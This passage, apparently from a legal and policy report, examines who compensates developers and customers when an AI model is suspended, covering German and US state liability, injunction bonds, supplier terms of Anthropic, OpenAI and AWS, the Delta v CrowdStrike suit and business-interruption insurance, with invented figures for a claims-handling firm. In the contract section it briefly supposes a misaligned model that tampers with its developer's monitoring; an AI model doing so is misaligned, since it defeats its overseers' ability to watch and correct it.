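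Such a suit can fail even when the order was unlawful, as it did for two other companies. E.ON claimed about €380 million for its reactors and EnBW €261 million. In 2016 regional courts in Hanover and Bonn dismissed both claims because the companies had not challenged the orders when they received them. German law bars official liability if the victim carelessly failed to use a legal remedy that would have prevented the loss, and a prompt challenge would have allowed the reactors to keep running. The Bundesgerichtshof later made clear in the sausage case that a badly argued challenge does not by itself bar a claim, but a company must still challenge the order, even if it wants to stay on good terms with its regulator.

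No court ever decided what the three lost months at Biblis were worth. That summer, parliament passed a law to phase out nuclear power by the end of 2022, and neither Biblis reactor restarted. The phase-out created a separate ground for compensation. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament could abandon nuclear power but had to compensate the companies for some losses. Some companies could no longer generate the full amount of electricity that an earlier law had guaranteed them. Some had also invested in their plants after parliament extended the reactors' lives in 2010, a decision it reversed months later.

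In March 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies a total of about €2.43 billion, including €880 million to RWE. In return they dropped their remaining lawsuits, including RWE's claim over Biblis. The government calculated the payments from electricity that the companies could no longer generate and investments that the phase-out had made worthless. It owed this compensation because a lawful statute had defeated expectations that an earlier parliament had created. RWE's €880 million was therefore not damages for an unlawful suspension, and compensation would have been due even if Hesse had never suspended Biblis.

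An AI developer could face the same sequence if a short emergency order led to a permanent ban. The developer would then need to record its losses under the order and under the ban separately, because it would have to prove different things to recover each.

American law offers less for an unlawful order. A court can set the order aside under the Administrative Procedure Act, but that statute does not allow money damages. An agency's lack of authority can also defeat a taking claim, as with the eviction bans discussed earlier. The Federal Circuit gave another example in the tomato case. The FDA had banned most cigarette vending machines, and the Supreme Court later ruled that the agency had no power over tobacco. The machines' owners sued for their losses and failed because the FDA had lacked that power.

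### Could a regulator post a bond?

American courts already have a way to compensate for some mistaken suspensions. A company that sues a competitor can ask for a preliminary injunction, which orders the competitor to stop doing something until the court decides the case. Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the company to provide security first, usually a bond from an insurer. If the court later finds that the competitor was entitled to carry on, the bond pays for the competitor's losses. The government doesn't have to provide this security.

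In 1990 Nintendo obtained an injunction against the Game Genie, a device made by Lewis Galoob Toys that let players alter Nintendo games, for instance by giving a character extra lives. The device stayed off the American market for about a year, until a court ruled that it did not infringe Nintendo's copyright. The court awarded Galoob the whole $15 million bond that Nintendo had posted, and an appeals court upheld the award in 1994. Galoob did not have to show that Nintendo had acted in bad faith.

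The bond also normally limits how much a party harmed by a mistaken injunction can recover. The Supreme Court said in *W.R. Grace & Co. v. Local Union 759* (1983) that such a party has no claim for damages without a bond. Judges may set the amount low, and often do for environmental groups and others who sue in the public interest. If a rival or a campaign group persuaded a court to switch off an AI model by mistake, the developer's compensation would depend on the bond the judge set at the outset.

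Rule 65(c) exempts the US federal government from having to post security when it seeks a preliminary injunction. English courts normally require anyone seeking an injunction to promise to cover the losses if it proves unjustified, but in *Financial Services Authority v Sinaloa Gold* (2013) the UK Supreme Court declined to require this of a regulator enforcing the law. It was concerned that the risk of paying would discourage public bodies from doing their job.

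A bond makes sense for Nintendo because Nintendo gains if the injunction is right, so it can weigh the sales it would protect against the money it might forfeit. A regulator has no such gain in its own accounts. In the earlier example, suspending a model cost 1,000 firms $450 million and prevented $9 billion of damage if the danger was real. At a 5 percent chance of danger, a regulator that had posted a $450 million bond would expect to forfeit $427.5 million. The expected benefit to the public would be $450 million, but none of it would reach the regulator's budget. A bond paid from that budget would therefore discourage suspensions that were worth making.

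A version funded by the treasury would avoid this difficulty. Officials would estimate the losses when they issued the order, a court would set a maximum, and the treasury would pay up to that amount if the model was cleared. The main advantage would be an official estimate of the cost before anyone switched anything off. The parties would still need a way to decide whether the suspension had been a mistake. In the Game Genie case, the judge only had to interpret copyright law, which courts can do definitively, but it may never be clear whether a model was too dangerous to leave running.

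### A model cleared after three weeks

Suppose the government suspends a model on suspicion of a serious danger, then clears it after 21 days without any change to its safeguards. Unlike with Fable 5, nobody can say that a repair removed the danger. On the invented figures used earlier, the developer loses about $115 million in revenue. The claims-handling firm loses $420,000 in profit and spends $90,000 on switching, for a total loss of $510,000.

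Under American law, both would probably recover nothing. A three-week suspension is too short to count as a taking, and the government's immunity for discretionary decisions would block a negligence claim unless officials had ignored a specific legal duty.

Under the German approach, the result would depend on what officials knew and when. If they had good grounds on the first day, the state would owe nothing for the original decision. But if tests on day 8 showed that the suspicion was baseless, and officials left the model off for another 13 days because nobody had read the results, the developer would have a good claim for the revenue it lost over those 13 days, about $71 million, less any costs it saved. The firm's claim would be much weaker, because it would have to show that officials owed it a separate duty.

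Under a rule like section 12 of the Food Safety Act, compensation would depend on the first few days of the suspension. The developer would recover its whole loss if officials missed the deadline or failed to persuade a court that the model had posed an imminent risk when they issued the order. Otherwise it would recover nothing, even if the model was cleared in the third week. Under a rule like section 14 of the Consumer Protection Act, the developer would recover if the model had broken no safety rule and the developer's own neglect had not prompted the order. Officials would probably allege neglect, for example that the developer had known about a weakness in its safeguards and told nobody.

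If the government had posted a bond, the developer would recover its loss up to the limit set at the start. A $40 million limit would cover about 35 percent of that loss.

The claims-handling firm would do badly under almost all of these rules, because they protect whoever received the order or owned the goods, and the firm only rents access to the model. Only a scheme like the EU's payments to vegetable growers would compensate it directly. If such a scheme paid half of lost profit and ignored switching costs, the firm would receive $210,000 of its $510,000 loss. Even if the developer recovered its entire $115 million loss, none of these rules would require it to share the money with its customers.

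## What can customers recover from the company that supplied the system?

A business customer will usually recover little or nothing from the company that supplied a suspended AI model. The standard contracts of Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business all rule out claims for lost profit, which is most of what a customer loses. They also excuse the supplier when a government orders it to stop. A developer that suspends a model on its own suspicion has weaker protection, but the customer could still expect little more than a refund for the days without service. Consumers in the EU and the UK have rights that a contract cannot remove, and can usually recover part of the subscription price.

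### The right to suspend

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let the company suspend some or all of its service if it reasonably believes that the service is at risk or under attack, that a customer is breaking the rules, or that serving the customer is illegal or has become materially more expensive. It can also suspend service if one of its own vendors, such as a cloud platform, cuts it off. Anthropic promises to make reasonable efforts to give notice and to restore access once the cause has gone. It accepts no liability for losses caused by a suspension on these grounds.

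The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement listed fewer grounds for suspension. OpenAI could suspend a customer if the law required it, if the customer broke the agreement, or if suspension was needed to prevent or end a "Security Emergency". Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had no separate clause excluding liability for suspensions and relied on the contract's general limits on liability. The current version, from January 2026, still excludes liability for lost profit and makes fees non-refundable, according to extracts in *OpenAI Business Terms* on ConductAtlas, a service that archives company terms.

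Amazon's cloud business, AWS, can suspend customers only for problems on their side, such as a security risk, an unpaid bill or bankruptcy (AWS, 2026). A dangerous model is not one of those grounds, but AWS can discontinue a service. It normally gives 12 months' notice before removing an important function, but can give less in an emergency or to comply with the law. It can also end a customer's contract immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities", so officials would not need to issue a formal order.

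Buying a model through a cloud platform adds little protection. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic as the seller of its own models on Bedrock, an AWS service that offers models from many developers. Anthropic's terms there have the same suspension clause and limits on liability. AWS itself sells some other models on Bedrock, including Alibaba's Qwen.

### Can a developer stop a model because it suspects misalignment?

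Suppose a developer finds signs that its model is misaligned, meaning the model pursues aims nobody intended. The developer stops selling the model while it investigates, although no law requires the suspension.

This suspension fits Anthropic's listed grounds only loosely. A "risk to" the service most naturally means a threat such as a hacker, not a danger the service poses to others. A model that tampered with Anthropic's own monitoring would qualify, but one that might quietly give customers bad advice would be harder to fit in. Anthropic could also rely on the cost ground if running the model safely would require much more supervision. Courts often read an unclear term against the company that wrote it, but that argument is weaker here because Anthropic's customers agree to treat neither side as the drafter.

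The May 2025 OpenAI wording fits a suspension over misalignment even less well. It defined a Security Emergency as use of the service by a customer, or by the customer's own users, that could reasonably lead to harm or a security risk. OpenAI could argue that any use of a misaligned model meets this definition. But OpenAI also promised to restore access once the customer had resolved the problem, which makes sense only if the customer caused it. ConductAtlas' machine-written summary of the January 2026 version describes the third ground as necessity to prevent harm. If the contract's wording is that broad, it would easily cover a suspension over misalignment.

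A provider could also argue that the law required it to suspend the system, even if no official had contacted it. Under the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

If the stop fits none of the listed grounds, it may be a breach of contract. Anthropic would then lose its complete exclusion of liability for suspensions but keep its general limits on damages. It could also deny any breach, because it sells the service "as available" and does not promise uninterrupted access. Customers who rely on a test version are in an even weaker position. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) rule out any warranty that previews and early-access products will stay available.

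A developer might instead describe the withdrawal of one model as a change to its product. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI had to notify customers of an update that materially reduced what the service could do. Customers then had five business days to decide whether to leave, on 30 days' notice. If a customer had committed to spend $720,000 over a year and left after paying $240,000, OpenAI could demand the remaining $480,000 at once, unless the customer had ended the contract for cause. It is unclear whether the suspension of a model would count as cause.

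### When a government order causes the stop

Force majeure clauses excuse a party that cannot perform because of an event outside its control. OpenAI's clause named governmental action as one such event, and ConductAtlas' *Provision record* shows that the company still had a force majeure clause in 2026. AWS's clause lists embargoes and government orders. Anthropic's one-sentence clause covers circumstances beyond a party's reasonable control, which would ordinarily include a binding order.

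The June 2026 directive was less straightforward, because it barred only foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An American customer with only American staff could argue that no law prohibited Anthropic from serving it. Anthropic would reply that it could not check nationality in time, and that its terms require only a reasonable belief. That reply is probably good enough for the first few days, but it would become less convincing if a suspension lasted for months and Anthropic made no effort to develop a way to check.

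California law governs Anthropic's contracts with American business customers, and it would help the company even without a force majeure clause. Section 1511 of the state's Civil Code excuses a party from performing when the law prevents it from doing so, even if the contract provides otherwise. A developer therefore could not easily promise customers that it would keep supplying a system despite a government order to stop, but it could promise to pay them something if such an order were issued.

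Force majeure does not easily cover a voluntary suspension, because the developer built the model and chose to suspend it. OpenAI's and AWS's force majeure clauses also do not excuse payment, so a customer with a minimum spending commitment may still owe money for a model it cannot use.

### The claims-handling firm's $450,000

The invented claims-handling firm lost $360,000 in profit over 18 days and spent $90,000 on switching, a total of $450,000. Its supplier's liability is capped at the fees the firm paid over the previous twelve months, which come to $720,000 at $60,000 a month. The cap alone would therefore not prevent the firm from recovering its entire loss.

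The cap hardly matters, because the contract excludes most of the loss before the cap applies. All three suppliers exclude lost profit, which removes $360,000 of the claim. Anthropic also excludes the cost of buying substitute goods or services, which probably removes most or all of the $90,000. OpenAI's May 2025 terms did not mention substitutes, so the firm could argue that the cost of switching was a direct loss, since it was replacing what it had paid for. AWS excludes all liability for the unavailability of its services, apart from service credits.

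This leaves the fee for the 18 days, or $36,000. The firm could claim even that only if the suspension breached the contract. If Anthropic suspended the model on one of its listed grounds, the firm would have no right to anything.

A cap matters more to new customers. If the firm had been using the model for only three days at the same rate, it would have paid about $6,000, and its supplier could owe no more than that. The cap would also matter in a very long suspension if the exclusions did not apply. The firm's loss after two years was about $3.3 million, more than four times the cap. Anthropic's terms limit damages to fees paid "in the previous 12 months" but do not state when the twelve months end, so a customer that waited a year before claiming might have paid no fees in that period. OpenAI avoided this by counting back from the event that gave rise to the claim.

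Suppliers have a reasonable case for these limits. A developer that had to cover every loss in the earlier example of 1,000 firms would owe $450 million, or seven and a half months of the firms' fees. It would have to raise prices for everyone, including customers who could manage without the model for weeks. Customers also know better than the developer what they stand to lose, and they can arrange a fallback.

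The case is weaker for small customers, who accept standard terms online and cannot bargain. It also does not justify keeping the fee for a service that the developer chose not to provide. A refund would cost the developer little, and the developer could easily calculate it without knowing anything about the customer's business.

### What service credits would pay

A service credit is a partial refund that a supplier promises when its service falls below an agreed level of availability. Anthropic's standard terms do not offer one. OpenAI uses "service credits" differently in its *Service credit terms* (2026), to mean balances that customers have bought in advance or received as a promotion.

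AWS does offer service credits. Its *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) credits 10 percent of a customer's monthly charges if availability is below 99.9 percent, 25 percent if it is below 99 percent, and 100 percent if it is below 95 percent. If the model were off for 18 days of a 30-day month, it would be available 40 percent of the time, and the claims-handling firm would get a credit of $60,000, or about 13 percent of its loss. If the 18 days were split evenly between two 30-day months, availability would be 70 percent in each, and the firm would get $120,000. A customer billed by the token would get less, because its charges would stop while the model was off. At the same average rate, its charges for the 12 days of use, and therefore its credit, would be $24,000.

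AWS's service credits probably would not cover a precautionary suspension. The agreement excludes events outside AWS's control, suspensions under the customer agreement and software problems that leave a model inoperable. It also counts failed requests only for models that are available on Bedrock, so a customer whose main model had been withdrawn could still be recorded as having 100 percent availability. Any credit goes towards future Bedrock bills, so it has little value to a customer that has moved to another supplier.

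### Rights that can override the terms

A 2019 EU directive on digital content and services gives consumers a right to a price reduction when a digital service does not match what the contract promised. The reduction covers the period when the service fell short, and the supplier cannot contract out of it. Consumers do not have to prove the supplier was careless. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives consumers a similar right for digital content.

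If a subscriber pays €20 a month and loses the whole service for 18 days out of 30, a proportionate reduction would be €12. The amount is harder to work out when only one model is suspended, because the subscriber still has part of what they paid for. The reduction may be zero if the subscription never promised that model. EU consumers may also be able to claim damages, depending on national law.

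These rights generally protect people who buy for private purposes. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* cover individuals in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, while separate business terms cover companies and developers. The claims-handling firm would get no price reduction under consumer law. A self-employed translator who used a subscription for work might not get one either.

Businesses have a better chance if they can show gross negligence, which roughly means failing to take even slight care. OpenAI's May 2025 terms lifted the exclusion of lost profits and the cap on damages in such cases. AWS does the same for customers in the EU. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, but a court might create one. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a waiver of liability for gross negligence after a child drowned at a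 city-run summer camp. It is less certain that a court would extend that rule to a contract between two companies that limits damages but doesn't eliminate them.

A developer that switches off a model to investigate a danger is taking care, perhaps more than it needs to, so the suspension is not grossly negligent merely because it is deliberate. A customer would have a better argument that the developer was grossly negligent earlier, when it began selling the model without running basic tests that would have revealed the flaw. The customer would then have to show that the careless launch caused its loss, and that it would have built its business on something else if the developer had tested properly.

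Showing that the developer knew it was breaking the contract would not help customers much either. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a company cannot limit its damages for wilfully injuring someone, but it allowed parties to limit damages for a pure breach of contract, even a deliberate one. A developer that stopped serving its customers without a contractual ground would usually have committed only a breach of contract, so it could still rely on a limit the parties had agreed.

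Large customers can negotiate their terms. The US government has its own version of the OpenAI agreement, which the government's purchasing agency approved on 30 April 2026. It entitles agencies to a proportionate refund if OpenAI discontinues a service they contracted for. OpenAI may suspend an agency only when the law requires it or in a Security Emergency, and only for as long as reasonably necessary. The agreement still excludes lost profit and keeps the twelve-month cap.

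A private customer with enough bargaining power could ask for more. If the claims-handling firm had negotiated a refund of its fees and up to $100,000 of its switching costs, it would recover $126,000, or 28 percent of its loss. This clause is easier to obtain than a promise to cover lost profit because the supplier could estimate before signing the most it might have to pay.

### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

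A lawsuit by Delta Air Lines against the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike is testing whether a customer with very large losses can recover more than a liability cap allows. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, an insurance company that monitors cloud outages, estimated that the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of those losses.

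Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days and put its losses at roughly $500 million. It sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court that October. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, Delta alleged that CrowdStrike had released the update without doing routine quality checks or sending it to a few machines first.

In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta's gross negligence claim against CrowdStrike go ahead. She relied on Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error, and on a public admission by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong". The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that she also allowed a computer trespass claim and a narrowed fraud claim over CrowdStrike's alleged promise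 not to install an unauthorised "back door" into Delta's computers.

The ruling came early in the case and decided less than the headlines suggested. A Georgia judge can dismiss a claim at this stage only if it is certain to fail, so Ellerbe did not find that CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* presented the ruling as largely a defeat for Delta, because Ellerbe had dismissed its claims about product liability and deceptive business practices. It also described the decision as a sign that the contract would cap any damages.

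AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* also described an argument that the contract and Georgia law limit what Delta can recover. CrowdStrike's lawyer expected to win outright or to pay no more than "single-digit millions of dollars". Under either outcome, Delta would recover less than 2 percent of its loss. No later ruling on these limits has turned up, and CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its financial filings, still lists the lawsuit.

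Some customers may have recovered money without winning in court. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that an insurer argued third parties had already fully compensated United Airlines for its losses from the CrowdStrike outage. The insurer had an interest in arguing this because it was trying to avoid paying United.

Delta's case is stronger than most customers' would be after an AI suspension. CrowdStrike broke its customers' computers by accident and admitted a serious mistake, whereas a developer that suspends a model acts deliberately and can give a reason. If Delta cannot recover more than its liability cap, the claims-handling firm has little hope of recovering more than its own.

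People who have no contract with the supplier are in an even worse position. In June 2025, CrowdStrike announced that a federal court had dismissed airline passengers' class action over the outage. The court relied on a law specific to airlines, but the same result could follow from ordinary negligence law. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses had lost customers when a huge gas leak drove thousands of residents from their homes. The California Supreme Court held that the businesses could not sue the gas company for negligence because they had lost only income and had suffered no injury or property damage. The insurance companies that hired the claims-handling firm would face the same rule if they sued the developer. They could still sue the firm under their contracts with it, and the firm might then owe them full penalties while recovering nothing from its supplier.

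### Laws that protect a supplier for obeying an order

American law sometimes protects a supplier whatever its contract says. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones and allocate materials and services for national defence. Under section 707, nobody is liable for damages or penalties that result directly or indirectly from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later rules the order invalid.

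Eastern Air Lines tested this protection by suing McDonnell Douglas for delivering dozens of jets late during the Vietnam War. A jury awarded the airline about $24.5 million. The manufacturer argued that military needs had caused the delay, though officials had often made their requests informally. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court overturned the award and held that complying with informal requests could also be a defence. If the government used the Act to suspend an AI model, a developer might be protected even if officials had made the request only by telephone.

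In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that section 707 gives a company a defence if somebody sues it, but no right to have the government repay what the company spends. Two chemical companies had sought reimbursement for their share of a $180 million settlement with Vietnam veterans. The government had required them to produce Agent Orange, a herbicide that the veterans blamed for their illnesses. A developer that settled with customers to preserve its reputation would likewise bear that cost itself.

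The Court left open how far the defence extends. The government had argued that the defence covers only claims by customers whose orders a company delays to fill the government's first. A government order to switch off a model for everyone would not fit that description, because nobody would be served ahead of anyone else. A developer might also lose protection if it went further than the order required. If the June 2026 directive had rested on the Defense Production Act, Anthropic would have had to show that disabling the models for Americans resulted at least indirectly from an order about foreigners.

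The directive was an export control, so section 707 did not apply. The main export statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, appears to have no equivalent. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act does protect anyone who acts in good faith under an order issued under that law. Presidents have sometimes used that Act to support export controls, so a developer would need to know which law an order relied on before counting on this protection. A developer using the standard contracts described above might not need the protection. It would matter most to a developer that had promised a large customer more than the standard terms provide.

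### A different claim: the subscribers' antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. Their case concerns that alleged agreement, not the suspension of a model they relied on, so it does not depend on any of the suspension clauses.

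Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The subscribers could cite Amodei's request as evidence that he knew cooperation was legally risky. The companies could answer that he probably would not have asked for permission to negotiate if they had already made a deal.

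The subscribers' main difficulty is proving an agreement. The US Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a lawsuit must allege facts suggesting that competitors actually agreed, not just that they behaved similarly. Executives who say in public that AI is moving too fast may each simply believe it. Asking the government to slow an industry down is also generally legal, even when competitors ask together.

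If the subscribers did prove an agreement, a safety motive might not make it lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A joint pause might be easier to defend if the companies showed that it was limited to a specific danger and lasted only as long as their tests. Successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their loss.

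Antitrust law therefore treats a joint pause more harshly than a suspension by one developer, which involves no agreement with a competitor. Developers can reduce this risk through section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets companies make a voluntary agreement that the government supervises and approves, and then use that approval as a defence to antitrust claims. In some emergencies it is also a defence to breach-of-contract claims. The government used the section in 2020 so that competing medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. If developers paused their models under such an agreement, their customers could be unable to recover compensation under either antitrust or contract law.

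## Will insurance cover the loss?

Insurance will usually not cover a customer's loss from a precautionary suspension. Ordinary business insurance requires physical damage, and most cyber insurance requires a hacking attack or an accidental failure. A developer's deliberate shutdown of a working model, even on government orders, is none of these. The best prospect is a newer kind of policy that pays a preset sum when an online service goes down, but it is unclear whether the withdrawal of a single model would count.

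### How a business-interruption claim works

Business-interruption insurance replaces income lost when a specified event stops a business from operating. Beazley's *Insured Policy Schedule* (2026) is a typical small cyber policy, which costs the British Kendo Association £138.88 a year.

The policy covers losses from the events it defines, such as a hacker breaking into the association's computers. If none of those events happened, the insurer owes nothing, however large the loss.

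This policy also has an eight-hour waiting period. Beazley pays nothing for an interruption that ends sooner, but it covers a longer one from the start. CFC's *Cyber Proactive Response* (2025), a policy from a specialist insurance provider, works the same way. With an eight-hour wait, the insurer would pay nothing for a seven-hour outage but would cover all ten hours of a ten-hour outage.

CFC then calculates the lost income by taking what the business would have earned and subtracting what it did earn and any costs it saved. If the invented claims-handling firm normally bills $50,000 a day, bills $28,000 during the suspension and saves $2,000 in costs, its insured loss is $20,000 a day. Both policies also cover reasonable extra spending to keep the business going, which could include the cost of switching to another model. Beazley's *Policy wording* does not treat wages for idle staff as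 a separate item, but it counts them when working out the lost profit.

Losses that appear later are harder to recover. The kendo association's policy covers at most 180 days from the start of the interruption and excludes "loss of market". If a client left the claims-handling firm for a year, the insurer would probably refuse to pay for most or all of that lost business.

Finally, the insurer subtracts the part of each loss that the customer has agreed to bear, £1,000 in this policy, and applies the limits and exclusions. The association has £500,000 of cover for failures of its own computers but only £100,000 for failures at a supplier. The gap is much wider in Beazley's *2024 2025 Breach Response Policy* (2024), a Canadian policy with limits of C$5 million for failures of the customer's own computers and C$100,000 for failures at a supplier.

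### Why property insurance does not pay

Most businesses buy interruption cover as part of their property insurance. It pays when a fire or flood damages the building and the owner can't trade during repairs, but suspending a model doesn't damage the customer's building or computers.

American courts have applied the damage requirement strictly. *Six Tips for Evaluating and Mitigating AI-Related Business Interruption Risk* (Palanda, 2026) cites two cases from the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Michael Cetta, Inc. v. Admiral Indemnity Co.* (2020), a federal court in New York held that losing the use of property was not enough without a physical change to it. A Florida appeals court reached a similar result in *Commodore, Inc. v. Certain Underwriters at Lloyd's London* (2022). A firm that can no longer send requests to a model will struggle to show physical loss if a restaurant that had to close its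 dining room could not.

Mondaq's *A-Eye on Coverage* is more hopeful, arguing that many traditional policies may cover AI losses and giving business interruption as one example. That may be right if the policy does not require physical damage, or if the AI failure causes physical damage, as when a faulty control system wrecks a machine. But a policy that requires physical damage does not help a customer whose only problem is that the model is off.

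### Closure by public authority

Some property policies also pay when an authority closes the premises. In the United States this cover usually requires physical damage to someone else's property nearby, for example when police seal off a street after an explosion. British insurers had sold some policies without that condition, and the pandemic led to a major dispute about what those policies covered.

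The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British insurers' conduct, brought a test case against eight insurers over 21 sample policies. It estimated that the outcome could affect 370,000 policyholders. In *FCA v Arch* (2021), the UK Supreme Court decided most of the important questions in the policyholders' favour.

Many of the policies covered losses from a disease that occurred within a certain distance of the premises, often 25 miles. The insurers argued that the government would have locked down the country even if nobody near a particular pub had been ill, so the local cases had not caused the pub's loss. The court rejected this argument and treated every case of the disease as an equal cause of the national restrictions, so the pub needed only one case within 25 miles.

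Other clauses depended on what the government had done. The insurer Arch covered loss when the "actions or advice" of an authority in an emergency prevented access to the premises, so advice alone could be enough. Hiscox's policies required "restrictions imposed" by an authority. The court held that a clear and mandatory public instruction could count as such a restriction even before it had the force of law. It also allowed claims by businesses that had only partly closed, such as a restaurant that stopped serving diners but sold takeaways.

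An informal government request to suspend an AI model might meet either test. But these clauses apply only when a business cannot enter or use its premises, and the claims-handling firm could still use its office. The firm would have a strong claim if "premises" in Arch's clause were replaced with "an online service that the business relies on".

The ruling on causes could help customers in a different case, where hackers break into several AI companies and a government responds by suspending all advanced models. A customer insured against a security breach at its own supplier could argue, by analogy, that this breach was one of the causes of the suspension, even if the government would have acted without it.

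### Would cyber insurance pay?

Cyber insurance is the most obvious policy to check because it does not normally require physical damage. Its interruption cover comes in four main kinds.

Security-failure cover pays when hackers or malicious software get into the customer's own computers, and system-failure cover pays when those computers break down by accident. Neither suits a firm that rents access to a model on someone else's machines, and Beazley expressly leaves third-party systems out of its system-failure cover. A business that runs its own copy of a model is closer to being covered, but a shutdown ordered by officials would not be an accident.

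Voluntary-shutdown cover seems closer to what is needed, because it pays for deliberate stops. An undated Corvus Insurance policy form covers the "reasonable and necessary intentional shutdown" of a customer's system to limit the damage from a breach or extortion. Beazley and CFC also cover shutdowns that a government requires. But all these policies cover only shutdowns of the customer's own systems in response to an attack or another security problem, so a suspicion that a model is misaligned would not qualify.

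A developer might be able to use this cover itself. Beazley defines a security breach to include a failure to prevent the use of computers "in an unauthorised manner", and jailbreaking a model is arguably such a use. If a government then orders the developer to shut the model down, the policy could cover the loss. The insurer might answer that a model's safeguards are not computer security, or that the cover applies only to what the government "expressly required". In June 2026, the US order covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic chose to shut out everyone. The terms of Anthropic's own insurance are not public, and a company of its size would negotiate them individually.

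The fourth kind, dependent business interruption, covers income lost because a supplier has been stopped. Most customers of a suspended model would need this cover. Beazley's policy requires "an unintentional and unplanned interruption of computer systems operated by a Dependent Business". Anthropic had not planned to withdraw Fable 5 three days after launch, but it did so intentionally, and the interruption must be both unintentional and unplanned. A customer could argue that the interruption was unintentional from its own point of view. English law, which governs the policy, lets courts read an ambiguous term against the insurer, but the wording most naturally refers to the supplier's intention. The customer would also have to show that the supplier's computer systems were interrupted, but Anthropic's were still running and serving other Claude models.

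CFC's policy requires a "sudden, unexpected and continuous outage" at a supplier that provides hosted computing services. The withdrawal of Fable 5 was sudden and unexpected, but the outage must also result from an attack, a software bug, a network or hardware failure, or a mistake by an operator. Access to Fable 5 ended because Anthropic switched it off. A customer might call the flaw in the model's safeguards a bug, but that flaw did not stop the model from working. Another Corvus Insurance form is even narrower and covers a supplier's outage only if a breach or an administrative error caused it.

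Customers would be more likely to recover their losses if the developer suspended a model because hackers had broken into its computers, perhaps to steal the weights. Most dependent cover includes security breaches at a supplier. The customer would still need to have bought the right cover. Hiscox's *CyberClear Admitted Cyber Coverage Part* (2019), for example, lists "dependent business interruption" and "dependent system failure" separately, each with its own limit.

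Insurers have a reasonable argument for excluding deliberate stops. Suppliers often discontinue products, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and an insurer that covered every such decision would be covering an ordinary business risk. A safety suspension is different because the customer cannot anticipate it, but standard policy wordings do not distinguish it from a discontinuation.

### Do policies exclude government orders?

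Some policies exclude losses caused by government orders, although the exclusion is often narrower than it sounds. Beazley excludes "seizure, nationalisation, confiscation, or destruction of property or data" by official order. The June 2026 directive did none of those things, since Anthropic kept its models and lost only the freedom to provide them to certain people. The distinction between a ban and a seizure makes it hard for a developer to claim compensation from the state, but it would help a policyholder claim on this kind of policy.

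To claim on insurance, a customer must first show that an insured event happened, and most claims over a suspended model would fail at that point. None of the 22 exclusions in CFC's policy mentions government orders, but that does not make a suspension insured, because exclusions only remove things from cover.

### Could recall insurance pay a developer?

Manufacturers buy product-recall insurance to pay for getting a dangerous product back from shops and customers. It typically covers notices, transport and disposal, and broader policies also cover lost profit. Most of this coverage is useless to a developer that rents out a model, because the developer's loss is the missing revenue, and it can withdraw the model from its own computers at almost no cost.

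Recall policies also tend to require that the product has caused, or would cause, injury or property damage. A precautionary suspension happens before anyone has established this. Some policies add cover for government-ordered recalls. That would suit a developer better, provided the insurer agreed to treat a hosted model as a product.

Insurance against a company's own errors may also not cover losses from a precaution prompted by another company's product. In September 2006 the FDA told Americans not to eat bagged fresh spinach because of an E. coli outbreak. Fresh Express, a large salad company, lost sales, although investigators traced the outbreak to another company's spinach. Its insurance covered contamination caused by its own errors, and a trial court awarded it about $12 million. In *Fresh Express v. Beazley Syndicate* (2011), a California appeals court reversed the award because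 the losses came from the outbreak and the FDA's warning, not from the company's own errors. A developer whose sound model was suspended along with a rival's flawed one could be denied coverage for the same reason. No recall policy written for a hosted AI model has turned up.

### The new AI exclusions and AI policies

Insurers have been rewriting their policies to deal with AI. Phillips (2026), in *Viewpoint*, counts more than 60 American insurance groups that have filed to adopt AI exclusions, though not all use them yet. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites press reporting that state regulators approved more than 80 percent of such requests.

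Many of these exclusions follow a template from Verisk, whose subsidiary writes standard wording for American insurers. Verisk's generative AI exclusion for general liability insurance took effect on 1 January 2026. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed a much broader exclusion, for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that under this wording an insurer could refuse to pay simply because somebody alleged that AI was involved.

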